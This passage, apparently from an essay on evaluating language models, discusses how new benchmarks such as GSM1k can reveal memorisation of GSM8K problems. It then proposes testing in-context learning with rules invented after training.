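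The last requirement is new tasks, because new questions alone may not be enough. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) used GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8K, which can reveal whether a model has memorised the original problems. But a model trained on thousands of similar problems is well prepared for both sets. A better test of learning from examples would use a rule that the researcher invented after training ended. One version of the prompt would state the rule, and another would only give examples of it.
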